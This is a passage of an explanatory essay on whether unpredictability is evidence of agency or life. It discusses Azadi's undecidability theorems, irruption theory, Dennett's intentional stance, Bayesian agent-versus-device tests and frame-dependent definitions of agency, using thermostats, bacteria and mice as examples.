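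He answers that the gerbil is easy to disconnect, whereas the noise in a brain may be impossible to separate from its thinking. That might save the proposal as an account of human freedom, but the example suggests that agency does not require unpredictability. With the gerbil unplugged, the program still works towards the same outcomes and adjusts when circumstances change, and it can settle ties by always taking the first option.

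Aaronson does not expect free people to be unpredictable in everything. He once wrote a simple program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next, and it was right about 70% of the time. He adds that if people were completely unpredictable, we could not speak of anyone's character. Predictions would trouble him if they were as accurate as physics allows and extended to the decisions that matter most.

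### Azadi's two theorems

Wolfram, Lloyd and Aaronson all write about free will. Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, claims that autonomy itself requires unpredictability. He defines autonomy as a system's ability to regulate itself and pursue objectives, which is close to the working definition of agency.

The first theorem is that an autonomous system able to pursue arbitrary goals is Turing-complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation a computer can. Roughly, performing a given computation is one possible goal, so a system that can pursue any goal can perform that computation. Long computations also need somewhere to store intermediate results. Azadi treats the environment as the unlimited tape on which a Turing machine writes, much as a person doing long division uses paper.

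The second theorem applies the halting problem. Because the system is Turing-complete, some questions about its future are undecidable, as they are for Rule 110. Azadi concludes that being unpredictable from outside is "constitutive" of autonomy, meaning that it is part of what autonomy is.

The second step is standard mathematics, so the result depends mostly on the first. That step relies mainly on the phrase "arbitrary goals", because performing any computation is already one of the goals an all-purpose system could pursue. The phrase also needs a limit, since no system could qualify if the goals included solving the halting problem.

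A bacterium swims towards nutrients and away from toxins, but it cannot take on the goal of finding the thousandth prime number, however much information it could store in its surroundings. If autonomy requires the ability to take on arbitrary goals, bacteria and chess programs are not autonomous, fruit flies are probably not either, and the theorem covers only a small group of very flexible systems. A bacterium may qualify if autonomy requires only self-regulation and some objectives, but then the proof does not apply to it.

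The proof also depends on the system having unlimited memory. A deterministic system with finite memory, including whatever it can use in its environment, has a finite number of possible states. It must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself. An algorithm can therefore determine whether the system will ever do a particular thing by running it until a state recurs. With 300 bits of memory there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe, so this method may be useless in practice, even though the question is still decidable.

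Azadi lists finite resources as a limitation. Lloyd introduced his time limit partly to address the same problem, and his result is therefore weaker: some decisions take longer to predict than to make, but they can still be predicted.

### Undecidable in general, predictable in particular

Even if an agent had unlimited memory, the second theorem would leave much of its behaviour predictable. In *Setting the Demons Loose*, Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) points out that the halting problem rules out a single algorithm that works for every case, but still allows several algorithms that each work for a broad range of cases. He also argues that irreducibility blocks prediction only at the highest standard of precision, and scientists usually need much less precision than that.

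Designers can also build a system so that certain questions about it are easy to answer. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) show that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard for its outputs. They propose that developers instead guarantee such properties through the design, starting with a requirement that the model always stops. A program can meet this requirement by counting its own steps and shutting down after a million.

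A robot's behaviour could be predictable in some respects and unpredictable in others. Suppose a robot can carry out any computation someone gives it, using as much paper as it needs, but checks its battery every second and returns to its charger whenever the level falls below 10%. No algorithm could determine, for every computation, whether the robot would ever write down an answer. Yet anyone who knew the design could predict that the robot would head for the charger at 9%. This predictable behaviour is important because it keeps the robot running.

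### The theorem does not run backwards

If Azadi's theorems succeed, they show that autonomous systems of a certain kind have undecidable futures. But an undecidable future does not imply autonomy, since Rule 110 has an undecidable future and pursues no goals.

*Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026) does not infer agency from computational difficulty. That inference is an easy mistake to make, partly because Azadi's title calls irreducibility the "foundation" of agency. The 2026 paper describes Azadi as deriving conditions for autonomous behaviour from undecidability, irreducibility and the link between an agent and its environment.

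The proof does imply that if a single algorithm could answer every question about a system's future from every starting state, the system would not be autonomous in the sense the proof requires. This could rule out a thermostat, but it would not identify which of the many remaining systems are agents. Those systems include every ordinary programming language, if memory is unlimited.

### Organisms that make themselves

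Some biologists define agency more strictly than the working definition does, but still do not base it on unpredictability. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that every organism, from bacteria to humans, is an agent and that no algorithm is. A cell makes its own proteins and membranes and maintains the internal conditions they need to work. Its first goal is to keep doing this, and nobody gave it that goal. An algorithm's goals ultimately come from the people who wrote it, chose its training data or set its task, even when the program can select among tasks without help.

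Jaeger does not require an agent to think or have intentions. His example of an agent is a bacterium that swims up a gradient of nutrients. If he is right, an observer who knows where the food is can often predict which way an agent will tend to move. On his account, the bacterium is an agent because it builds and maintains itself, so moving more erratically would not make it more of an agent.

Jaeger's definition differs from the working definition in requiring that an agent's goals come from within. A chess program meets the working definition but not Jaeger's. He has a reason for this distinction, since a bacterium dies if it stops maintaining itself, while a program loses nothing by being switched off. But evolution shaped the bacterium's goals as programmers shaped the program's, so "from within" needs a careful definition. AI agents have become much more capable since 2023, which counts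 against Jaeger's view that algorithms would remain narrow tools but does not answer his point about where their goals come from.

### Purpose as unexplained noise

Irruption theory connects agency and unpredictability more directly. In *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami start from an old puzzle. A man called Sid climbs a hill because he wants to, but a process in his brain also triggers the climb. If that process is a sufficient cause, his wanting to climb seems to play no part in causing it.

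They propose that a theory of purpose must pass a test. Behaviour directed at an end must, at least in principle, be measurably different from behaviour that is not, and the difference must not be one that physiology already explains. The theory then rests on three assumptions:

- An agent's motives make a difference to the physical processes behind its behaviour.
- Nobody can measure how they do so.
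- Those physical processes do not fully determine the behaviour.

Motives should therefore show up in measurements as changes that cannot be predicted from physiology alone. Froese and colleagues call these changes irruptions. They suggest that the body amplifies them and is organised to respond in ways that serve the organism's goals. An increase in purpose should then appear as a local rise in unpredictability and as faster production of entropy, a measure of physical disorder.

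Irruption theory makes a prediction, though its authors describe the theory as speculative. They say it is consistent with research linking brain fluctuations to people's behavior in tasks. But the brain may fluctuate more during a task for ordinary physiological reasons. Unexplained variation could also come from an unmeasured cause, as when an unseen regulator switches two genes on and off together. To support the theory, researchers would have to rule out such causes, and the theory's second assumption prevents them from observing the proposed cause directly.

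Froese and colleagues cite Aaron Schurger and others, who point out that anyone who traces an action to a noisy trigger in the brain must explain why the noise belongs to the agent. Under irruption theory, the noise belongs to the agent because the agent's motives produce it, but that is the claim the theory was meant to establish.

Even if the theory is correct, it predicts unpredictability only at a fine level of detail. When Sid decides to climb the hill, his neurons might become harder to predict while his friends become more confident that he will soon be at the top.

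### Control needs predictable results

*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* also suggests that acting makes a system less predictable. This 2026 work represents an agent by its internal state S, its action A and the state S′ that follows, and measures predictability as

P = MI(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)).

H is the uncertainty of each quantity in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. MI is the number of bits of information that the state and action together provide about what follows. P cannot exceed one half, and according to the theory, agents stay below that limit in practice because they give up some predictability to be able to act.

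However, a lower P does not always mean that an agent is harder to forecast. For example, a thermostat might alternate between "too cold" and "OK", turning the heating on in the first state and off in the second. The state, the action and the next state each have one bit of uncertainty, and the state and action determine the next state, so P is 1/(1 + 1 + 1), or one third. Leaving the action out gives 1/(1 + 1), or one half. Including the action lowers the score, even though anyone who knows the thermostat's current state can predict everything it does.

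*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* adds that intelligent action requires controllable outcomes, so an agent's state and action must leave little uncertainty about what happens next. A driver whose steering wheel turned the car left or right at random would be very hard to predict but unable to control where the car went.

The same problem arises when the chance is inside the agent. Lloyd observes that people usually flip a coin when they cannot decide, and the result then determines what they do. Imagine a woman who always returns lost wallets because she thinks it is right. A surgeon implants a device in her brain that uses radioactive decay to make her keep one wallet in ten at random. She is now less predictable, but she has less control over what she does, because one time in ten her action does not depend on her values.

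### A reliable person

Before the operation, her friends could predict that she would return any wallet she found, because they knew what she cared about and that she would act on it. It would be odd to conclude that she was not acting freely or was not an agent. Compatibilists, who hold that free will is possible in a deterministic world, can say that a free action is one that comes from what the person cares about, as hers did.

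Their opponents can ask whether she could have kept a wallet. Some compatibilists do not think freedom requires that ability. Others think it is enough that she would have kept it if she had chosen to. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that AI systems could in principle be free, and that deterministic hardware does not by itself rule this out. But it still requires a free agent to have real alternatives, and acknowledges that it is unclear how a system built on deterministic algorithms could have them.

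That is a serious problem for some kinds of compatibilism, but it comes from determinism and has little to do with prediction. If fixed rules leave the woman without alternatives, she lacks them even if nobody can predict her choice. Her friends do not remove any alternatives she does have by guessing that choice correctly.

Someone who thinks freedom needs unpredictability might reply that a reliable person became reliable through earlier choices that nobody could have foreseen. Aaronson mentions a similar suggestion by the philosopher Robert Kane, that people exercise freedom only in a few decisions that form their character and otherwise act automatically. A free person could then be predictable most of the time. But this version of the view is hard to apply to other agents, such as a bacterium or a chess program, because they have never made decisions of that kind.

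Krumm and Müller test the importance of prediction with a thought experiment about John, a cook who can make thousands of different breakfasts. One evening, scientists scan John and his apartment perfectly, put the data and a powerful computer in a safe, and let the computer simulate what he will do. In the morning, John remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The scientists then open the safe and find that the computer predicted the omelette.

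Krumm and Müller argue that the speed of the prediction is irrelevant, because whether John chose freely cannot depend on whether the computer finished half an hour before breakfast or some time afterwards. This removes much of the importance that Wolfram and Lloyd give to the lack of shortcuts. For Krumm and Müller, it matters whether the computer could have predicted the choice without representing John's thoughts about his wife. If it could, he might reasonably worry that those thoughts had nothing to do with his choice. If every successful prediction has to include them, he can regard them as the source of the choice.

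They conjecture that most computations are like this, in that anyone who reproduces the results must run something very close to the original process. They have not proved the conjecture and found it difficult even to state precisely, but their point about speed does not depend on it.

Aaronson finds this kind of prediction more troubling. He argues that no one could in practice tell a perfect predictor of a person from a second copy of that person, so it would be unclear which one was real. That is a hard question about identity, but John would still have agency, because the man in the kitchen and the copy in the safe would both be choosing breakfast for the same reasons.

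## What does count as evidence of life or agency?

Surprising behavior can be weak evidence of agency, although some agents are predictable and many unpredictable things are not agents. An observer who can test the object usually learns far more from testing it than from being surprised by it.

### What a surprise is worth

Suppose someone finds an unfamiliar gadget rolling around a room and gives it a 10% chance of being an agent. Suppose also that 90% of agents would surprise this person, but so would 60% of comparable non-agents. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Among 1,000 such gadgets there would be 100 agents, of which 90 cause surprise, and 900 non-agents, of which 540 do. The probability that a surprising gadget is an agent is then

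90 / (90 + 540) ≈ 14%.

The observer could instead put the gadget down in several different places and see whether it always gets to the same spot. Suppose 80% of agents reach the same end from altered starting points and only 4% of non-agents do. Out of 1,000 gadgets, 80 agents and 36 non-agents would pass, so a pass raises the probability to

80 / (80 + 36) ≈ 69%.

Agents are 20 times as likely as non-agents to pass this test, but only 1.5 times as likely to cause surprise.

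Surprise would count for more if fewer non-agents caused it. If only 5% did, it would raise the probability of agency to 67%. Experts are sometimes in this position, since a mechanic who knows the usual faults finds few ordinary machines surprising. Surprising behavior also counts for more if it serves an outcome, as when the boat in the racing game turned out to be collecting points. Repeated surprises may add little. Six would raise the probability from 10% to 56% if they were independent, but a single loose wire could cause all six.

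A marble in a bowl is one of the few non-agents that would pass the test, because it rolls to the bottom wherever someone releases it. A harder test would put an obstacle in the way. The marble would stop behind it, but a mouse heading for food would go around it.

### Signs of life

Evidence of life comes from how a thing uses matter to maintain itself and from the traits it passes on. The NASA definition requires both self-maintenance and evolution, but an observer can look for each separately.

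Metabolism is the set of chemical reactions through which an organism takes in matter and energy and uses them to build and run itself. A biologist can give a cell food containing a rare form of carbon and later find that carbon in the cell's proteins and membrane. A car also takes in fuel and gives off waste, but it does not use the fuel to make its own parts.

In the early 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela made self-production the core of their theory of life, which they called autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making". *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) similarly describes the simplest living organisation as a network of reactions that produces and repairs itself, including a membrane that controls what enters and leaves. The membrane and the reactions depend on each other, because the membrane keeps the reactions' ingredients together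 and the reactions replace the membrane's molecules. A mule counts as alive by this standard even though it cannot breed.

Viruses are the best-known hard case. They evolve quickly, which is one reason flu vaccines need regular updates. But a virus particle has no metabolism outside a cell, and inside one it relies on the cell's machinery to reproduce. So it meets the evolutionary half of the NASA definition but not the self-sustaining half. Some biologists reply that the living stage of a virus is the whole infected cell. Both sides agree on what viruses do and disagree mostly about whether to call them alive.

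A flame draws in fuel and oxygen, and its heat keeps the reaction going. But it inherits nothing from the flame that lit it that natural selection could favour. A piece of paper, for example, burns the same way whether someone lights it with a candle or a match.

People also disagree about whether life has to be chemical. Agüera y Arcas argues in *Is Life a Form of Computation?* that life is computational at its core. One of his examples is a self-copying machine that the mathematician John von Neumann designed as a cellular automaton in the 1940s. It first ran successfully on a computer in 1994. The machine has 6,329 cells and a tape of instructions 145,315 cells long. It follows the instructions to build a second machine and copies the tape for it, which takes 63 billion steps.

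An error in copying the tape of von Neumann's machine could pass to later generations, so the machine has something like heredity. But it does not feed or repair itself, so it would fail the self-maintenance test even if life did not have to be chemical. Robots that gathered their own materials, repaired themselves and evolved would be harder to classify, because the working definition would exclude them only for not being chemical. None of these judgments depends on whether the behavior is surprising. Anyone who understands von Neumann's design can predict that the machine will copy itself.

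### Agents that maintain themselves

In the late 1950s the biologist David Rogers filmed a human white blood cell crawling after a single *Staphylococcus aureus* bacterium and engulfing it. The Templeton Foundation's *Biological Agency* (2023) uses the film to ask what agency is, and notes that biology has no widely accepted theory of it. The bacterium moved more erratically than the white blood cell but had less control over where it went, since this species cannot swim and its surroundings must have been pushing it.

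Barandiaran and colleagues propose three conditions that a system must meet to be an agent:

- **Individuality.** The system sets itself apart from its surroundings. A gas in a container fails, because only the container holds it together.
- **Asymmetry.** The system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings. A kitten fails while its mother is warming it, although it benefits.
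- **Normativity.** The activity follows a goal or norm that comes from the system itself, so that it can succeed or fail. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body, but they fail this condition because they serve no such norm.

The third condition would exclude a spasm no matter how hard it was to predict.

Asymmetry is difficult to define, because an agent and its surroundings always affect each other. Supplying the energy is not the mark of an agent, since a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Barandiaran and colleagues write S for the state of the system, E for the state of its surroundings and p for a condition that governs how they interact. In simplified form, their equations are

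dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S).

In the first two, each side changes in a way that depends on both. In the third, the system itself changes the terms of the interaction at certain times. Someone who dives off a cliff falls in the same way as someone who slips, but the diver's own movements started the fall. The bird changes p by slightly adjusting its wings.

As in Jaeger's account, the norms come from a living thing's need to keep rebuilding itself, so a shortage of food is bad for a bacterium regardless of what an observer thinks. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, adds that goals replace equilibria in such systems. The marble at the bottom of the bowl is at equilibrium and can stay there indefinitely, but a cell at chemical equilibrium would be dead.

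Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, since a process other than metabolism might sustain itself in a comparable way. Life is sufficient only in organisms that are actively regulating themselves, which excludes a dry seed.

Not everyone in this tradition accepts that simple organisms have goals. In *Strange (mental) machines*, Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands describe a rival view that a cell is complicated machinery and its apparent purpose is an illusion produced by how people see the world. They also ask how a bacterium could evaluate its own condition. If it does so through chemical changes, and those changes need evaluating too, the process never ends. If the changes are blind mechanisms, it is unclear what calling them evaluation adds. A defender of goals in simple organisms can answer that the norm does not require the bacterium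 to evaluate anything, because some changes keep it going, others destroy it, and its machinery tends to produce the first kind.

Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands (2024), in *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency*, also object to the asymmetry condition, because inanimate things affect their surroundings too, as wind does when it erodes a rock. They suggest comparing how much the system and its surroundings each determine the system's next state. A system with the greater influence would be hard to predict from its surroundings alone, but not necessarily for someone who could also see inside it.

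### The intentional stance

Another approach is to consider what makes a thing easier for an observer to predict. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act to get what it wants.

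The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a thing really does have beliefs if attributing beliefs and desires to it reliably predicts its behaviour across a wide range of cases. On this account, a kind of predictability is evidence of agency. If all such predictions about an object failed, its behaviour would give an observer no reason to call it an agent.

The strategy works on surprisingly simple things. Dennett applies it to a clam that stays shut until it is convinced the danger has passed, and to thermostats that turn off the boiler when they come to "believe" the room is warm enough. He also reports an electrician's advice that lightning "wants" to find the best way to the ground.

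Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks this goes too far. He proposes that we should attribute goals only when doing so unites behaviour that would otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose a sea animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One trigger and one movement explain everything, so there is no need to mention a desire for food. But if an animal digs in one place, climbs in another and waits in a third, and these actions share only that each is likely to get it food, then the goal explains something that a list of triggers would not. It also allows predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow". A thermostat fails Bennett's test because it has one kind of input and one kind of output.

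### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They put a triangle in a small simulated world with walls and four coloured balloons, and asked which of two kinds of explanation better predicted its path. A "device" chooses each move by a fixed rule, based on its last move and what is directly in front of it. An "agent" is trying to reach one of the balloons. Both kinds can make occasional random errors. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

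P(agent | path) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device)),

where each M is the probability that explanations of that kind assign to the path, averaged over all of them.

When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the probability that it was an agent rose to about 99.9%. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because a simple device would have been unlikely to get there at all. Running in circles and following walls were overwhelming evidence that it was a device.

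Orseau and colleagues also had the triangle move at random for 100 steps. Neither kind of explanation predicted this path well, but the device explanations did slightly better. The probability of agency fell from 50% to 8%, so unpredictable movement was evidence against agency in this world.

That result depends on which goals the calculation includes. A prey animal that zigzags to avoid capture might look like a faulty device, because the only goals included are balloons. Changing goals can also make an agent look like a device. In one trial, the triangle headed towards one balloon and then turned to another. It looked like a device until Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that occasionally switch goals.

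They place the thermostat on a "knife edge" because two descriptions of it, "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature", are about equally simple.

### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. It criticises methods that look only at what a system actually does, including that of Orseau and colleagues, because a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is as effective as a device built for the purpose. Under the paper's definition, the rock is not an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

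One of their examples is a mouse on the middle square of a row of three. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90% and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time and slips to the other side the rest of the time. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%,

compared with 30% if it heads left. Now suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips to the opposite side 75% of the time. Heading left then gives the 70% chance. A mouse that wants cheese should switch to heading left once it has had enough trials to notice the change. If it keeps heading right, it was probably following a habit.

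This is an intervention, like knocking out a gene, and it can distinguish systems that look identical to someone who only watches. It can also distinguish a thermostat from a mouse, which the test with altered starting points might not do. A thermostat brings the room back to 19°C whether it starts at 10°C or 15°C. But if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep turning it on, making the room even colder.

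Kenton and colleagues add that the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring. They therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because training adapts to new consequences and the finished program usually does not. Current language models complicate this distinction because, even with fixed weights, they can try a different action during a task when one is not working.

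The two sets of criteria give these answers for a thermostat and for a bacterium that steers by how well its own metabolism is running:

| Criterion | Thermostat | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | No: a factory made its parts | Yes: it builds and repairs itself |
| Asymmetry | Arguably: it switches the heating | Yes: it powers and directs its swimming |
| Its own norms | No: the owner chose 19°C | Yes: it needs food to keep existing |
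| Adapts if its actions have new effects | No, though its designers would | Yes, if its metabolism registers the change |

The last answer would be different for some bacteria. *Escherichia coli* swims towards certain chemicals even when it can't use them as food, because it responds to the chemical and not to any benefit. If a nourishing chemical became useless, a single cell might keep swimming towards it. Over many generations, natural selection could produce cells that ignored it, so evolution would have the same role as the thermostat's designers.

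### Why researchers disagree about thermostats

Recent papers mostly exclude thermostats, for different reasons. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems into three classes. Systems in the first class simply react, those in the second also have internal states but process information by fixed rules, and those in the third have rules that change as a result of their own activity. Only systems in the third class can be agents, though belonging to it is not enough to make a system an agent. The paper puts on/off thermostats in the first class and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in the second, so neither kind qualifies.

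According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a thermostat is not an agent because it only compares the temperature with its setting and does not judge how significant anything is. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) focuses on the deliberate agency behind human decisions, and treats thermostats and even cells as agent-like only in a broad, metaphorical sense. But Pacherie points out in *Agency* (2026) that philosophers who start from intentional human action find it hard to give a positive account of anything simpler.

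In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) offer a reason why such disputes persist. They start from four conditions close to those of Barandiaran and colleagues and argue that each requires a choice that the system does not settle. Someone has to decide where the agent ends, for example whether a stick in a person's hand is part of the person. They must also choose which variables to include when asking what caused an action, which goals are meaningful, and which changes count as adapting. The choice of goals matters because even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C fits the goal "set the room to 20°C". Abel and colleagues call a full set of these choices a reference frame.

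The fourth choice explains much of the disagreement about thermostats. A thermostat changes its output when the temperature changes, but the rule it follows stays the same. It therefore adapts if a changed output counts as adapting, but not if the rule itself must change, as Kagan and colleagues require.

Agency may depend on a frame and still be an objective feature of the system. Kagan and colleagues object that frame-dependence would make it a property of someone's perspective instead, but this does not quite follow. A train passenger is moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and is still relative to the seat, and both are facts. Similarly, once people have agreed on a frame, they can find out whether a thermostat is an agent in that frame, and they can be wrong.

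Barandiaran and colleagues raise a harder objection. If every agent needs an observer to draw its boundary, then the observer, who is also an agent, needs another observer, and so on forever. They avoid this regress by starting with systems, such as cells, that produce their own boundaries. Abel and colleagues could reply that it is still a choice to treat the self-produced boundary as the one that matters. That choice has a basis, though, because a cell produces its own boundary and a thermostat doesn't. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that people might choose frames by how well the frames help them explain and predict.

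### Is "agent" only a label for ignorance?

A frame is different from a lack of knowledge, since two engineers who know everything about a thermostat can still choose different frames. *Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, instead proposes that, in many cases, agency is just what people see when they cannot explain or predict something. For example, a character in a video game seems clever until the player learns its patterns, and a user may sense a hostile mind in a misbehaving program where the programmer sees a bug. In the discussion below the post, its author goes further, denying any absolute difference between true and apparent agency and claiming that humans would have no agency to a superintelligence.

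The post excludes randomness that people understand, so coin tosses do not refute this view. It is about cases where an observer cannot make a useful prediction at all, such as a tornado that keeps turning towards someone who is trying to escape. One reader replied that a tornado that really did follow a person would be evidence of purpose, because this is so unlikely to happen by chance. The author answered that the person's movements might be disturbing the air and steering the tornado. Either way, the tornado has become more predictable, since the person knows where it will go next.

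Other readers gave examples of agency that remains even when someone fully understands the system. One pointed out that a predictable player may seem stupid but is still making choices, so the post confuses agency with intelligence. Another had written a simulation of a robot that hunts for food particles. He knew exactly how it worked but still thought it had a limited kind of agency.

The post accurately describes how people often react to machines. As an account of agency, it implies that a gadget stops being an agent for anyone who reads the manual, even though the gadget has not changed. The post's author would accept this. Dennett himself wrote in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategies for predicting it, but he did not conclude that attributing beliefs and desires is a sign of ignorance.

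Dennett gives his reason in *The intentional stance*, where he imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. He argues that if they never thought of people as having beliefs and desires, they would miss something "perfectly objective", the patterns in what people do. Suppose a woman takes a bus to the station, and on a day without buses she takes a taxi. The Martians could calculate both journeys atom by atom, but they would not notice that both get her to her train.

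Learning how something works can show that it is not an agent. An object that never bumps into walls may seem to want to avoid them, until we learn that it turns whenever a wall is in front of it. The mechanism is simpler than the supposed desire, so the desire no longer explains anything. But the mechanism is often far more complicated than the desire. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a neural network within AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Although the network chooses moves by a fixed calculation and its programmers can read every number in it, it is still much simpler to say that it is trying to win.
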